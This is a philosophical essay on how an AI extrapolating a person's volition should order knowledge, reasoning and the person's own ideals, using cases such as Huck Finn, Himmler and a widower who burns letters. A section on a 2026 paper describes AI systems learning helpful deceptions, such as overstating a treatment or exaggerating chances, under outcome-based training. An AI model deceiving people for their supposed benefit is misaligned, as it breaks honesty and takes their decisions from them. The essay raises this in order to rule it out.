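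Bennett's other example shows that the trouble lies in the principles, which does not mean that people should follow their sympathies. Heinrich Himmler told his generals in 1943 that they had seen the corpses lying in rows and had stayed decent, and that this had made them hard. He presented hardness as an achievement, which it would not have been if the work had never troubled them. Bennett reports that Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor blamed on a division in his mind. If the doctor was right, Himmler felt some pity and held an ideal that required him to overcome it, and making him more the person he wished to be would have ended his symptoms by removing the pity.

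Bennett advises keeping principles but checking them against one's sympathies, and revising the principles when the two clash badly. That is sound advice for a reader who already knows which of Huck's two sides is better. An AI that wants to rely only on Huck has to reach the same result from his own views. It could say that the ideal isn't Huck's because he learned it from his town, but people learn good ideals from their towns too. Asking for his values when he is calm, as Watson suggests, wouldn't help either, because he would still say that helping a slave escape is stealing.

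Frankfurt's later work offers a more promising approach. He writes that a person may think an action right, or even required, and then find he can't bring himself to do it. What people care about doesn't depend on what they think they care about, and they are often wrong about it. This fits Huck well, since he believes he cares about returning Miss Watson's property and discovers in the canoe that he cares more about Jim.

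Judging people by what they can't bring themselves to do has two problems. Frankfurt grants full authority only to cares that a person stands behind, and Huck is ashamed of caring about Jim. The test also favours anyone who has managed to suppress his better feelings. Himmler felt sick and went ahead anyway, so by this measure he really did care about hardness. An AI that uses this test will protect Jim from Huck, but it will find nothing in Himmler that would protect his victims.

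### Wanting to be loyal and impartial

Ruth runs a bakery and has to dismiss one of her two bakers. Joan lent her money when the business was failing, but the other baker is plainly better at the job. Ruth wants to be a loyal friend and an employer who has no favourites. She has held both ideals for years and has tried to live up to them.

Ruth has committed herself to two conflicting ideals, unlike someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to be. Buss (2022), in *Personal ideals and the ideal of rational agency*, argues that such conflict is a normal result of having ideals. People are committed to being good enough in roles such as parent, friend, teacher and citizen, and each commitment imposes requirements independent of the others. These requirements can therefore conflict even when the person has made no mistake.

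The self-endorsement condition therefore has an order problem of its own, even before knowledge or reasoning is considered. If the AI first makes Ruth as loyal as she wishes to be, she may come to see impartiality between Joan and a near-stranger as coldness, and stop wanting it. If it starts with impartiality, she may come to see loyalty at work as favouritism. Either Ruth would be content with what she had become. Asking the present Ruth which ideal should come first doesn't help if she wants both equally.

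Sometimes the conflict is less deep than it looks, and knowing more settles the ideal. Buss observes that people's ideals become more definite partly as they try to make them fit together. Ruth may realize that loyalty to Joan never meant keeping her in the job, and that she can be loyal by repaying the loan early and finding Joan other work. People also usually aim to be good enough, which leaves some room for other commitments. Frankfurt suggests that someone torn between worldly success and peace of mind will often find, as they learn what each involves, that they love one more.

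But Joan might be sixty and unable to find other work, and Ruth might fully understand both ideals. Buss argues that coherence is good but that gaining more of it sometimes means giving up too much. Ruth could avoid the conflict by caring less about her friends or less about fairness, but she would be a lesser person for it. She would also have changed her ideals to suit the procedure that was meant to serve them.

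The philosophers mostly describe what the conflict does to the person and say little about how to resolve it. In the 1971 paper, Frankfurt says that someone with an unresolved conflict among their second-order desires may end up with no preference about which desire should move them. In severe cases they can't act at all, or they watch their own actions as a bystander would. Watson suspects that someone split badly enough between two standpoints in effect has none. In a footnote to the 2005 lectures, Frankfurt allows that some conflicts within a person may be irreducible, and that such a person can only cut one part off from the other or live with the turmoil. If he is right, an AI that reports a single wished-for version of Ruth has invented that version.

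Arbital's example of incoherent preferences is someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could ask them to choose from all three at once, work out which they would enjoy most, or explain that their preferences are circular and see what they then ask for. If their answer varied wildly with the wording of the explanation, the helper could return to one of the simpler methods. The helper could also just let them choose and make sure that nothing on the pizza is poisonous. On Arbital's account, a helper shouldn't serve pepperoni to a vegetarian just because it would taste best, so enjoyment doesn't automatically override an ideal.

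The last method suits Ruth better than the others. Working out which choice she would enjoy more doesn't help, since she isn't trying to enjoy herself. An AI can make sure that she has the figures right and knows Joan's prospects, and then leave the decision to her. But this works only if Ruth is there to decide, so it can't be used for the task that Yudkowsky set, which requires working out what Ruth wants without asking her.

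### Ideals that refuse correction

Some people's ideals include a wish not to learn that those ideals are mistaken. Suppose Oskar, a widower, has very little interest in the truth and takes every opportunity to stop himself inquiring and to make his comforting beliefs permanent. He wants to be a man who had a happy marriage. When he finds a bundle of his wife's letters to somebody else, he burns them unread. If he could alter his own mind, he would make himself unable to wonder what they said.

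If the AI starts with the self-endorsement condition, it gives Oskar what he wants. If it then recites the letters to him, he will explain them away, because he has become someone who does that. If it starts with knowledge, he learns that she was planning to leave him. He might then be appalled that he ever thought of burning the letters, or he might wish he had never read them and ask to have the old belief back.

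In the second case, Oskar still holds his ideal after learning the facts. The informed Oskar wants the actual Oskar to stay deceived, so both support an AI that leaves him alone. A wish for comforting falsehoods therefore doesn't always make the conditions conflict. They conflict if the informed Oskar would want the actual Oskar to know the truth, and the actual Oskar can't tell whether he would without thinking about what he is avoiding.

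He may also underestimate how many false beliefs he is choosing. His daughter knows about the letters. If she ever mentions them, the Oskar who can't doubt his marriage will conclude that she is lying, and may cut her out of his will. He wanted comfort about his wife and never meant to wrong his daughter. An AI could explain this risk to him in general terms, without revealing what the letters say, and ask whether he would still want to be unable to doubt his marriage.

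However, refusing to reconsider something can be sensible. A recovering gambler may wish to be someone who never again weighs the case for one small bet. Frankfurt goes further and argues that rationality requires treating some questions as closed. If somebody had to deliberate carefully about whether to destroy the world to avoid a scratch on his finger, something would be wrong with him even if he decided against it. Similarly, most mothers don't treat loving their sons as an open question.

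The gambler expects further reasoning to go wrong, as it has before, and wants protection from a mistake, whereas Oskar fears that his reasoning would be correct. The mother differs from Oskar too, because she can learn everything about her son and love him just the same. Frankfurt's view allows for such learning. He thinks people should watch for signs that they have misunderstood themselves or what they love, and that after this there is nothing more to get right.

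Suppose a woman wishes never to doubt her religion. She says that her doubts come when she is tired and lonely, and have nothing to do with whether the religion is true. If so, she is like the gambler. But many closed groups teach their members to explain every doubt this way, so the AI shouldn't take her word for it. Her explanation is a claim about her own mind, and the AI can check it by working out what she would think when rested and among friends. If the doubts disappear, her wish protects her from a real weakness, but if they remain, the reason she gives for it is mistaken.

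She might reply that she wouldn't want to doubt even then. In that case her ideal is unconditional, and no check that relies on her reasons will work. The AI has to choose between her wish and the truth. Whether it should follow her wishes about the procedure is a separate question.

### What people say they want to become

Huck, Himmler and Oskar are extreme cases. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin studied ordinary ideals by asking 800 people to rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. They also asked 958 people who knew the participants well to rate the participants' traits and say how they wanted those traits to change. Both groups wanted less change in moral traits, such as honesty, compassion and fairness, than in traits like anxiety, sociability and productiveness. This remained true after Sun and Goodwin adjusted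 for how people had rated the traits.

Under the self-endorsement condition, people who want to be calmer and more productive, but about as honest as they are now, could get what they want. This would improve their conduct less than Yudkowsky's word "humane" suggests. Sun and Goodwin also found that people's wish to improve a trait was less closely related to their shortcomings in it when the trait was a moral one. The condition may therefore do little to improve some of the people who are worst to live with.

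However, people can value a trait without wanting to change it. A woman may care about honesty more than anything else but have no wish to become more honest because she thinks she is honest enough. If she learned that she often lies, she might badly want to stop. Low figures for moral change could therefore reflect weak ideals or flattering self-assessments, which the informational condition would correct.

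People can name a moral improvement when researchers ask for one directly. In *How and Why People Want to Be More Moral* (2024), Sun, Wilt and colleagues asked roughly 1,800 people to describe one change that would make them more moral. The most common answers were about compassion, and people more often wanted to do more good than to do less harm. The best predictor of how much they wanted the change was whether they thought it would improve their own lives. The findings are encouraging about the content of people's moral ideals, but they can't show how much those ideals matter to people compared with being less anxious, because the researchers asked only about moral changes.

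*Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), by Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin, reports four studies that asked healthy young people whether they would take drugs to improve various abilities. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to the self, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as memory. This difference disappeared when an advertisement presented a drug as enabling people to be who they really are, rather than making them more than they are.

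Some of the reluctance may have been about taking drugs, which extrapolation doesn't require. The advertisement's effect is more troubling, because changing the wording made the same improvement more attractive. Fred might say no if an AI asked whether he wanted to become a different, less hateful man, but yes if it asked whether he wanted to be free to be himself. The AI would then have to decide which answer reflected his ideal.

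### Finding the true self

In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that observers were more likely to attribute a person's behaviour to the true self if they thought the behaviour was good, and that this depended on each observer's own morals. An AI that learned from people how to recognise a true self might therefore learn their moral views instead.

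One of their three studies described a man called Mark. In one version, Mark believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. In another, he believes there is nothing wrong with it but has negative feelings about same-sex couples, which he tries to overcome. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to see the side of Mark that favoured homosexuality as his true self, whether that side was his feelings or his beliefs. So observers tended to identify Mark with whichever part of him agreed with them, rather than consistently with his beliefs or his feelings.

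The general tendency to see the true self as good has held up in later work. De Freitas and colleagues (2018), in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures*, found it in Colombia, Russia and Singapore as well as the United States, and even among people with a low opinion of humanity. Newman and Knobe were also on that team, so this isn't an independent test, but the findings suggest that the tendency isn't just American or a form of general optimism.

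Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, uses this to argue against the philosophical tradition that began with Frankfurt. Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and most people say that the craving isn't part of her true self. In a reversed case, Sandra is disgusted by heroin but wishes she weren't, because her friends all use it and she wants to fit in. She rejects her disgust just as she rejected her craving, yet people tend to think that the disgust belongs to her true self. Knobe thinks that people's answers in both cases depend on their judgment of heroin, not on Sandra's second-order desire.

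To keep heroin from influencing people's judgments, Knobe describes a student who is drawn to one subject but thinks on reflection that she should study another. He says most people see her true self in the unreflective attraction. If he is right, a rule based on second-order desires contradicts the common verdict in two of the three cases.

This research concerns what people believe about true selves, and those beliefs could be wrong. Someone who agrees with Frankfurt can reply that the reversed Sandra really does want to use heroin, in the sense that matters, and that observers are too fond of her to admit it. An AI that follows this reply will help her start using heroin, while one that follows the observers will keep her off it because they disapprove of it.

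The second AI would seem to be reading Sandra's mind, which is the danger of training a system on people's judgments about a person's true self. In Huck's town, the judges would probably have said that his true self was his conscience, and that his friendship with Jim had led it astray. Most readers today would say the reverse. A system trained on either group would present that group's judgment as a fact it had discovered about Huck.

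It could try to keep the judges out by relying only on Huck, asking him in neutral words, on different days and in different moods, and ignoring any answer that changed with the wording. That would show more faithfully who he wishes to be, and on most of those days he would say he wished he were the sort of boy who could have turned Jim in.

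## The case for applying knowledge and reasoning first

Huck might give a better answer if someone corrected what his town had taught him before asking who he wished to be. One could try to settle other conflicts the same way, by adding knowledge and reasoning first and consulting the person's ideals only then. Yudkowsky comes close to proposing this order for CEV, and the best-known full-information accounts work similarly.

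### Defining wisdom in stages

A reader asked Yudkowsky whether the most desirable volition might belong to a rare few, whose vision everyone else would share once they were wise enough. He replied that an AI can learn what "wise" means only from people's own judgments of wisdom. But it can't ask how Fred would define wisdom if he were wiser, because it would already need a definition to imagine the wiser Fred. In the same way, he wrote, you can't ask which definition of the invented word "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier.

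His solution begins with improvements that the AI can imagine without knowing what wisdom is:

1. Imagine that Fred knows more and thinks faster, and ask him to define wisdom.
2. Imagine that Fred is wise by that definition, and ask him to define wisdom again.
3. Keep asking each wiser Fred for a new definition, while keeping track of the growing distance from the actual Fred, until the definition settles.

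Suppose Fred thinks wisdom means having a long memory and talking slowly, like the oldest man on his island. Then he learns how often the old man has been wrong about the weather, and decides that wisdom means changing your mind when the evidence changes. Once he is good at that, he may notice that he gives his neighbours forecasts when they come to him for comfort, and decide that a wise person can also tell which of the two somebody needs. If later versions of Fred are happy with this ideal, the sequence ends.

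Yudkowsky compares extrapolating Fred's volition to climbing a mountain from the foothills, which represent Fred's present self. Fred's extrapolated volition is the result of this process, so it can't guide the steps that lead to it.

This avoids the circle, but so would a sequence that started with Fred's ideals. Fred already has a definition of wisdom. An AI could make him wise by that definition, ask him for a better one, and only then add knowledge. This sequence would also start from where Fred is now, and it would use no term before someone had defined it. But by Fred's current definition, becoming wise would mean learning to talk slowly. Oskar, who burned his wife's letters unread, might define wisdom as leaving such things alone, and making him wise by that definition would strengthen the habit. The reason for starting with knowledge must therefore be that uninformed definitions tend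 to be bad, and that claim needs its own argument.

Changes in the first stage of the sequence also affect every later stage. If the honest official loses his ideal while picturing the house he could buy, he may define wisdom as knowing what is worth having, and he will then be a man who takes bribes when he forms every later definition.

Yudkowsky didn't insist on a single order of evaluation. If extrapolated people failed to agree under one order, he would not object to a rule that tried a second, as long as it didn't go through every possible order looking for one that produced agreement.

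### Whether learning produces agreement

Yudkowsky also claims that knowing more and thinking faster make people's extrapolated wishes more alike, because some disagreements come from different guesses about simple facts and others from poor solutions to problems that more thought would solve. But he expects the self-endorsement condition to help as well, since some divisive impulses would matter less if people were who they wished to be. The prospect of agreement is therefore no reason to apply knowledge and reasoning before ideals.

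Learning can also reveal disagreement. A couple may both want to buy a certain house until they find out there is a nightclub next door, which delights one and appals the other. Thinking can widen a disagreement that already exists. If Helen thinks her lodger is a thief, her neighbour thinks he isn't, and each is biased towards recalling arguments for their own view, they will end up further apart.

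One person's wants can also conflict. A man who wants to drink less and see more of his friends may not have noticed that his friends meet only in pubs.

### Railton and Lewis

Peter Railton's theory of a person's good explicitly puts knowledge and reasoning first. On this theory, something is good for a person if a fully informed and fully rational version of them would want the actual person to want it. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. The informed Lonnie knows that clear liquids would help and milk wouldn't, so he would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. Railton thinks people often discover such interests by accident. If Lonnie happens to drink water and feels better, he will probably reach for water next time, even if he never works out why.

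The philosopher David Lewis also starts with information, or something close to it. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), he argues that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, valuing something means desiring to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it.

Lewis and Railton therefore both inform the person first and then ask about his second-order desires, but they ask different questions. Suppose the official has pictured the house and now wants the bribes. Lewis would ask whether he wants to want them. If he is ashamed of being tempted, he doesn't, and he still values honesty. Railton would ask what the informed official wants his actual, uninformed self to want, and he might answer that a man who has never pictured the house should be spared the temptation.

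A theory that puts knowledge first can therefore preserve a person's self-ideals, provided the person still holds them after gaining the knowledge. An official who had lost his ideal completely might want to want the bribes, and might recommend that his actual self take them. Neither Lewis's theory nor Railton's gives much support to thinking for longer. Lewis asks for vivid imagination, and Railton defines rationality mainly as choosing efficient means to one's ends.

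### Ideals that contain beliefs

Ideals often depend on factual beliefs, which is a simple argument for correcting those beliefs first. For example, the man who admires his grandfather for hiding refugees doesn't know that his grandfather was actually an informer. If an AI makes him more the person he wishes to be before he learns this, it has to choose between modeling him on the actual grandfather and the imagined one. If he learns the truth first, he can say that he wants to be someone who hides refugees, and the AI can aim for that.

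This settles conflicts in which the person would agree beforehand that a fact counts against the ideal, as the doctor who kept silent would. It would also settle Huck's conflict, if his principles rest on false beliefs about black people. It doesn't settle Ruth's, because she could know everything about her two bakers and still want to be both loyal and impartial. It also doesn't settle what to do about facts that destroy an ideal without giving a reason against it.

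Sometimes the dependence is reversed, because people's character affects what they conclude from a fact. A jealous husband learns that his wife came home late on Tuesday and takes it as a sign of an affair. Everything else he learns about her week adds to his suspicion. If he wishes he were less jealous, granting that wish first would let him draw sensible conclusions from the same facts.

The argument therefore supports correcting a belief before applying an ideal that depends on it. It also supports applying an ideal before any learning that depends on that ideal. An AI could try to work out these dependencies case by case, but it would then be following them rather than a fixed order of conditions.

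### Mistakes about means

Information also keeps people from pursuing their aims in ways that won't work. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man who wants a gin and tonic is about to mix one from a bottle that contains petrol. If he knew, he would put it down. His aims would not have changed, and hardly anyone would deny that the informed man speaks for him. The same is true of Fred and the diamond. Information can also help people pursue their ideals. A man who wants to be calmer and punches cushions to let off steam would presumably like to know if the punching makes him angrier.

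However, the conditions rarely conflict in these cases. Applying the man's wish for calm and the facts about cushions gives the same result in either order. Conflicts arise when information changes what someone wants for its own sake, as it did for the official.

It would be hard to forbid such changes and let the informed self correct only the means, because people don't come with a list of ultimate aims to hold fixed. A machine built to make paperclips could learn everything about steel and keep the same goal. But the official wants money for the house, and wants the house partly because his neighbours would respect him, and he may never have asked himself whether he cares about their respect for its own sake. If he did have a complete and consistent list of ultimate aims, the AI could look up the best way to achieve them, and there would be little left to extrapolate.

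### Having nothing left to learn

A more ambitious argument assumes that nothing is valuable independently of what people care about. If so, once someone knew every fact, nothing further about the world could help them decide what to want, and whatever remained undecided would be up to them. Anyone who knows less has a reason to hesitate, since some unknown fact might change their mind. This would give knowledge a special place among the conditions, because there is no comparable point at which someone has obviously thought for long enough.

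The argument does settle some conflicts. If two versions of a person disagree only because one knows less, it supports preferring the one who knows more, provided that version knows everything. An official who knew only what bribes could buy would have no special authority, because he would still not know about the school roof.

But two people can both have nothing left to learn and still disagree, as the honest official and the crook do. The argument also doesn't settle which ideal Ruth should follow. If people can never work out from facts alone what to want for its own sake, Ruth will still face the same choice when she is fully informed.

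The argument applies only to complete information, which an actual AI will never be able to give its imagined Fred. To justify adding the facts it has, the AI would have to show that the missing ones were unlikely to reverse the result.

Nor will the argument persuade Oskar. He knows that he may be missing something, and wants to go on missing it.

The argument supports applying reasoning first only when the reasoning uncovers something. If full information includes all the consequences of the facts, a fully informed person has nothing left to deduce. If it doesn't, further thought can supply the missing consequences. But when Helen goes over the same grievances again, she learns nothing new about the world.

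### Why idealize at all?

All these arguments assume that informed desires count for more than uninformed ones. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, questions whether someone who believes that desires make things good is entitled to assume this. He compares informing people to checking that a watch's battery is charged. Checking makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so the watch can be wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would always be correct, and there would be no such reason to check. Similarly, informing people makes sense if they are trying to find out what is good independently of their desires. If their desires make things good, that reason doesn't apply, and it is unclear why we shouldn't use the desires they already have.

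One argument for using informed desires is that they give more plausible results than actual desires. Enoch accepts this for the sake of argument, but objects that the move is ad hoc. The theorist begins with actual desires, sees that they often lead people to things that are bad for them, and adjusts the theory until the results improve. Lewis had also suggested that people already justify their values this way, by trying to imagine an option fully before deciding whether it is good. Enoch replies that they do so because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that they are discovering values that were already there. He is more lenient towards theorists who admit that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer informed desires as a replacement for it.

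The same challenge applies to the order of the conditions. Someone might put knowledge before ideals because that order is more likely to save Jim. That is an excellent reason to want Jim saved by whatever method works, but it doesn't come from Huck. If informing Huck first produced a different Huck than first making him more the person he wishes to be, each Huck would prefer the order that produced him.

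Sobel replies that information has a purpose even if no values exist independently of desires. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. In Sobel's view, her desire is in a sense for the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would have. Informing her makes her desire more truly a desire for its object. Sobel, borrowing a phrase from Sidgwick, says she needs a "perfect forecast", emotional as well as intellectual.

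He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They are only trying to give her an accurate impression of each flavour, so they don't need to know which one she will choose or believe that there is a best one she ought to choose.

This is a good answer to Enoch because the procedure has a fact to get right, namely what an option would be like, rather than how valuable it is. Sobel also doubts that anyone adopted full-information accounts to get answers they had already decided on, since critics often complain that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want.

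Sobel's reply gives some support to informing people before consulting their ideals, because being brave is also an option, and someone who has only read about storms may want a kind of bravery that doesn't exist. The reply also explains what is wrong with the half-informed official, since an accurate forecast of taking bribes would include the school roof and the fear of getting caught. But it justifies only information about the options, so it is no reason to tell Betty that she took up her cause to impress Beatrice, unless knowing would change what campaigning is like for her. The philosopher Dale Dorsey points out that idealization can play very different roles in theories of this kind.

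Sobel's reply doesn't support putting reasoning first, because Helen's twenty arguments did not give her a better idea of what it would be like to live with an honest lodger. Sobel mentions a different rationale, which he finds in the spirit of David Hume, that might cover reasoning too. On this view, the purpose of reason is to discover what is true, so a person who forms desires knowing all the truth is more rational. He sets this rationale aside because Lewis and Williams did not ask for all the truth.

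The ice cream test also raises the problem of order again. The testers vary the order because one taste affects the next, and a glass of water removes most of the effect, but some experiences change a person more lastingly. In earlier work, Sobel pointed out that nobody could sample all their possible first kisses to compare them, since after a few they could no longer experience one as a first kiss. An AI could imagine many copies of the person, each with a different first kiss, but someone would then have to compare their reports without having had the same experiences.

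### When the informed self is a stranger

Enoch also argues that only a person's actual desires can connect her to her good without making it alien to her. Sobel answers with everyday examples. If you would love butter pecan ice cream once you tried it, it suits you, even if you don't want any now. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be very strange to refuse their advice because the desires it produced might not be your own.

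Learning everything is a much bigger change than learning about a restaurant. No human brain could hold all the facts, so a fully informed Anna would need a far larger mind and would probably think in concepts the actual Anna doesn't have.

Suppose this informed Anna advises her to spend her savings on copper wire and bury it under the garden in a particular pattern. When Anna asks why, her adviser replies that the reason can't be put into any human language, but that Anna would agree if she knew it. Even if this is true, Anna can't tell whether her adviser has seen something wonderful or has just turned into a creature that likes buried wire. She does understand the value of giving the money to the hospital, which could treat forty people with it.

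To make an ant that knew everything, we would have to replace almost all of the ant, and few people would think the result revealed what the ant had wanted. People have more in common with their informed selves than ants do, because they can follow explanations, question their own desires, and be glad that somebody corrected them. An informed Anna therefore has some claim to speak for the actual one, but that claim is much stronger for conclusions the actual Anna could eventually follow than for the wire.

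One remedy is to give Anna's informed self less knowledge. Sobel notes that Williams asked only that people have no false beliefs, and that Lewis asked only for completely accurate powers of imagination. Anna would easily recognize such a version of herself. But this version would still have a lot to learn, so nobody could defend her authority by saying that her knowledge was complete. That defence works better the more an informed self knows, but the added knowledge also makes it harder to see why she speaks for Anna.

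Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating gradually. He can imagine handing control to a volition that nobody understands, but he would want an understandable reason, since otherwise he finds it hard to remember why he cares. He would let medium-distance future selves decide whether to go further. In Anna's case, a version of her with ten more years of education could look into the wire and say whether to trust whoever recommended it. That Anna might not understand it either, but she could at least refuse for reasons the present Anna would accept.

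Zhuang finds a similar gap in a case without superhuman minds. David is miserable in a foreign country and feels like turning on the radio, though it has only boring news. He doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. The informed David would want him to want to go, and Zhuang asks what could explain this. If only the informed David can tell why, then what is good for David seems to depend on what David thinks is good, which is circular. If the explanation is that David already loves music, the theory relies on his present desires and leaves out people who would love music but have never heard any. If the explanation is that the informed David would become a music lover, the actual David, who feels nothing about music, seems to have no reason to care.

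The case of the David who feels nothing about music is relevant to whether knowledge should come first, because a procedure that adds knowledge first takes its answers from a person whom the knowledge has changed. But as an objection to Railton it seems too strong, because the informed David knows how the actual David would react. If the actual David would start enjoying the festival ten minutes after arriving, it is good for him, whatever he feels about music now. If he would enjoy it only after years of study, the informed David knows that he would be bored tonight and would want something else for him.

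Zhuang's objection is stronger against a simpler theory that David should get whatever his informed self would enjoy. An AI that applies knowledge first can avoid that mistake, but only by checking its answer against what the actual David can care about.

### Accuracy and honesty as constraints

The 2026 paper *Position*, by Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan, proposes that developers train AI to be competent, which includes solving the user's actual problem, within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The AI looks for the best solution that satisfies all three, and it may not sacrifice any honesty for a better result. If no solution satisfies them, it can always refuse. This would give the three standards more force than applying them first, since later conditions may undo the effect of an earlier one. Under the proposal, even the wishes of perfectly idealized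 people could not override a constraint.

Kazeev and Phan need the honesty constraint because they want developers to judge AI by results instead of by users' approval. An AI trained only to get good results would learn that lies are sometimes useful. Patients may take a treatment more reliably if the AI overstates how well it works. A runner may train harder for a marathon if the AI exaggerates his chances, and someone with a doomed business plan may drop it if the AI leaves out certain facts. Kazeev and Phan call this the "paternalism loophole". Unlike flattery, such deception is meant to benefit people rather than win their approval, so scoring an AI on results doesn't distinguish a helpful lie from a helpful truth. They therefore rule out lying regardless of the results. The AI may still choose what to emphasize and when to bring things up, as an honest doctor does.

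Suppose knowledge is applied first, and the informed Oskar wants the actual Oskar to stay deceived about his marriage. An AI that simply followed this wish could tell Oskar that his wife never wrote to anyone else. Kazeev and Phan's AI could not say that, though it could decline to discuss the letters.

In practice they accept some compromise, because people will abandon an assistant that scolds them for wanting a sales pitch. Their AI may help write a persuasive pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. They would also let it leave out information when the law requires it to, but would prefer that it say it has done so.

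They defend the constraints mainly by arguing that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal. They compare these to what Rawls called primary goods, such as liberties and income, which he thought people would want whatever else they wanted.

This is a good argument for the AI's own accuracy. Even an AI that meant to keep Oskar deceived would have to know about the letters to keep them away from him. But the informational condition concerns what the imagined Oskar knows, and the AI can know everything about the letters without settling whether he should know about them. Money is also useful for almost any goal, yet a monk who has taken a vow of poverty can turn it down, and its usefulness doesn't show that he secretly wants it. Anna's ideal of never asking her brother for proof is a similar vow.

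The argument is weaker for honesty, because a rule against lying makes a difference mainly when a lie would be useful. Following the rule in those cases can't be justified only by its usefulness in most other cases.

A better defence is that an AI that lied whenever it expected a lie to help would sometimes be wrong about that, and nobody who knew about the policy could trust its encouragement. The runner would start to discount everything it said about his chances. This is a strong reason for an AI to be honest with people, but it isn't a reason to rank knowledge above ideals when working out what they want. An AI could act on Fred's ideals without first correcting his beliefs and still be completely honest, if it told him it was doing so.

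## The case for applying the person's own wishes first

Another way to settle the order is to ask the person. CEV includes a clause for this, telling the AI to extrapolate people's wishes "as we wish that extrapolated". In Yudkowsky's example, the AI checks whether Fred wants a desire or a part of his personality included before it works out his extrapolated volition.

Yudkowsky gives a reason for relying on Fred here when he discusses the suggestion that an AI should extrapolate people's compassion but not their hatred. He asks how anyone knows that compassion is better. Someone made that judgment, and Yudkowsky would rather build people's ability to make such judgments into the procedure than guess which emotions are good. The alternative to letting Fred decide what would count as improving him is letting a programmer decide.

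Fred's wishes can't come strictly first, though, because the AI needs a way to find out what they are. Yudkowsky accepts that the process can't start from nothing, so he says the programmers have to choose a satisfactory starting procedure. The AI can then use it to ask people what procedure they would prefer, and switch to that one. The starting procedure will still influence the answer somewhat, just as the wording of the advertisement for enhancement drugs influenced people's willingness to take them.

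### Which Fred decides what to leave out

The clause can fit with the sequence in the same paper that adds knowledge first and consults Fred's idea of wisdom later, though the two seem to conflict. The clause concerns which parts of Fred the AI should work with, and the sequence concerns what would make those parts wiser. Fred could first tell the AI to ignore his envy, and the AI could then add knowledge to the rest of him and ask for a definition of wisdom.

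It is less clear whether the present Fred or a better-informed Fred decides what to leave out. Yudkowsky writes both of what Fred wants included and of what he would want included, and the second phrase could refer to the better-informed Fred. Asking early works better for the honest official. At the start he would want his appetite for gain left out, so a vivid picture of the house would have no appetite to double. If the AI showed him the house first, he would drop his ideal and want the appetite counted. But if the AI asked Huck early, he would tell it to leave out his sympathy for Jim, which he considers a weakness.

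The AI could handle both the official and Huck by setting a desire aside without deleting it, informing the rest of the person, and then asking again. The official would still say no, because nothing had tempted him in the meantime. Huck might ask for his sympathy back if he had learned that his town was wrong about black people. This seems the best way to reconcile the two passages, but it is only partly reliable. Huck might need his sympathy to take in what he was learning, since without it he could find out everything about how Jim misses his children and feel nothing.

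The clause also covers only desires and parts of the personality, so no one can use it to exclude facts. Oskar, for example, can't keep his wife's letters from the imagined Oskar. But he can ask the AI to leave out his capacity for doubt, and the imagined Oskar will then read the letters and explain them away.

### Rosati on what kind of person to be

Connie Rosati's 1995 paper on full-information accounts gives a deeper reason for starting with the actual person. Norlin (1995) illustrates it with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand fully what this is like for everyone, her informed self would have to feel the friends' discomfort, which takes empathy the woman may not have. The informed self might then want her to be more tactful. Rosati objects that the actual woman may not care what this empathetic person wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate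 and needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would like one.

Empathy is probably an improvement and a love of chocolate probably isn't, but that is a judgment about what kind of person to be, which is the question the woman was asking. If the AI gives her empathy so that she can answer, it has already decided much of the answer for her.

According to Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), Rosati allows that an informed self can have authority over us, even if it isn't literally the same person as we are, if its standpoint addresses the concerns that made us want a wider view. She worries that informing someone changes them so much that we can't be sure they won't acquire traits we find repugnant. For example, someone who had vividly imagined every cruelty in history might want less cruelty, or might no longer mind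 it.

Rosati also doubts that a fully informed adviser is possible. You can compare licorice ice cream with peach because tasting one doesn't change what you like. But a person choosing between a life of attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity is also choosing which feelings to develop and which to stifle. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that they had no settled personality from which to prefer one. Norlin points out that Rosati does not prove this adviser impossible, and only insists that trying to imagine one leads to difficulties. Those difficulties are enough to cause a problem for extrapolation, because an AI would have to give the adviser some personality, and the personality it chose could determine the advice.

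In 1996 Rosati added a requirement about the conditions themselves. On her view, called two-tier internalism, something can be good for a person only if she would want it for her actual self under suitable conditions, and conditions are suitable only if the actual person would care about what she would want under them. This requirement would give people some control over how an AI idealizes them. Anna would presumably care what she would want if she knew whether her brother was ill. The recovering gambler might not care at all what he would want after a brilliant speech in favour of one small bet, and if so, the AI should not use the speech to work out what is good for him.

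Even this requirement doesn't put the person's present wishes entirely first. Rosati asks what people would care about in what she calls ordinary optimal conditions, which Norlin describes as being free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Oskar is distressed, and the letters in his hand contain the available information, so he would have to calm down and read them before his opinion of the informed Oskar counted. That is still far less than knowing everything. Norlin thinks Rosati might even accept an account that asked what people would want if they knew all they were capable of knowing.

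Shemmer suggests a different check, which is that the informed self should give only advice it could justify, at least in principle, to someone the actual self has good reason to trust. The actual self needn't understand the justification, and this requires less than his approval. Shemmer imagines a man whose fully informed self has converted to a religion, which the facts permit but don't require, and now wants the actual man to convert too. Hearing this doesn't by itself give the actual man a reason to convert. The check would rule out the convert's advice and allow a doctor's. However, Shemmer also argues that full-information accounts with this limit no longer match what we ordinarily think is good for people.

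### Beaulieu's reply

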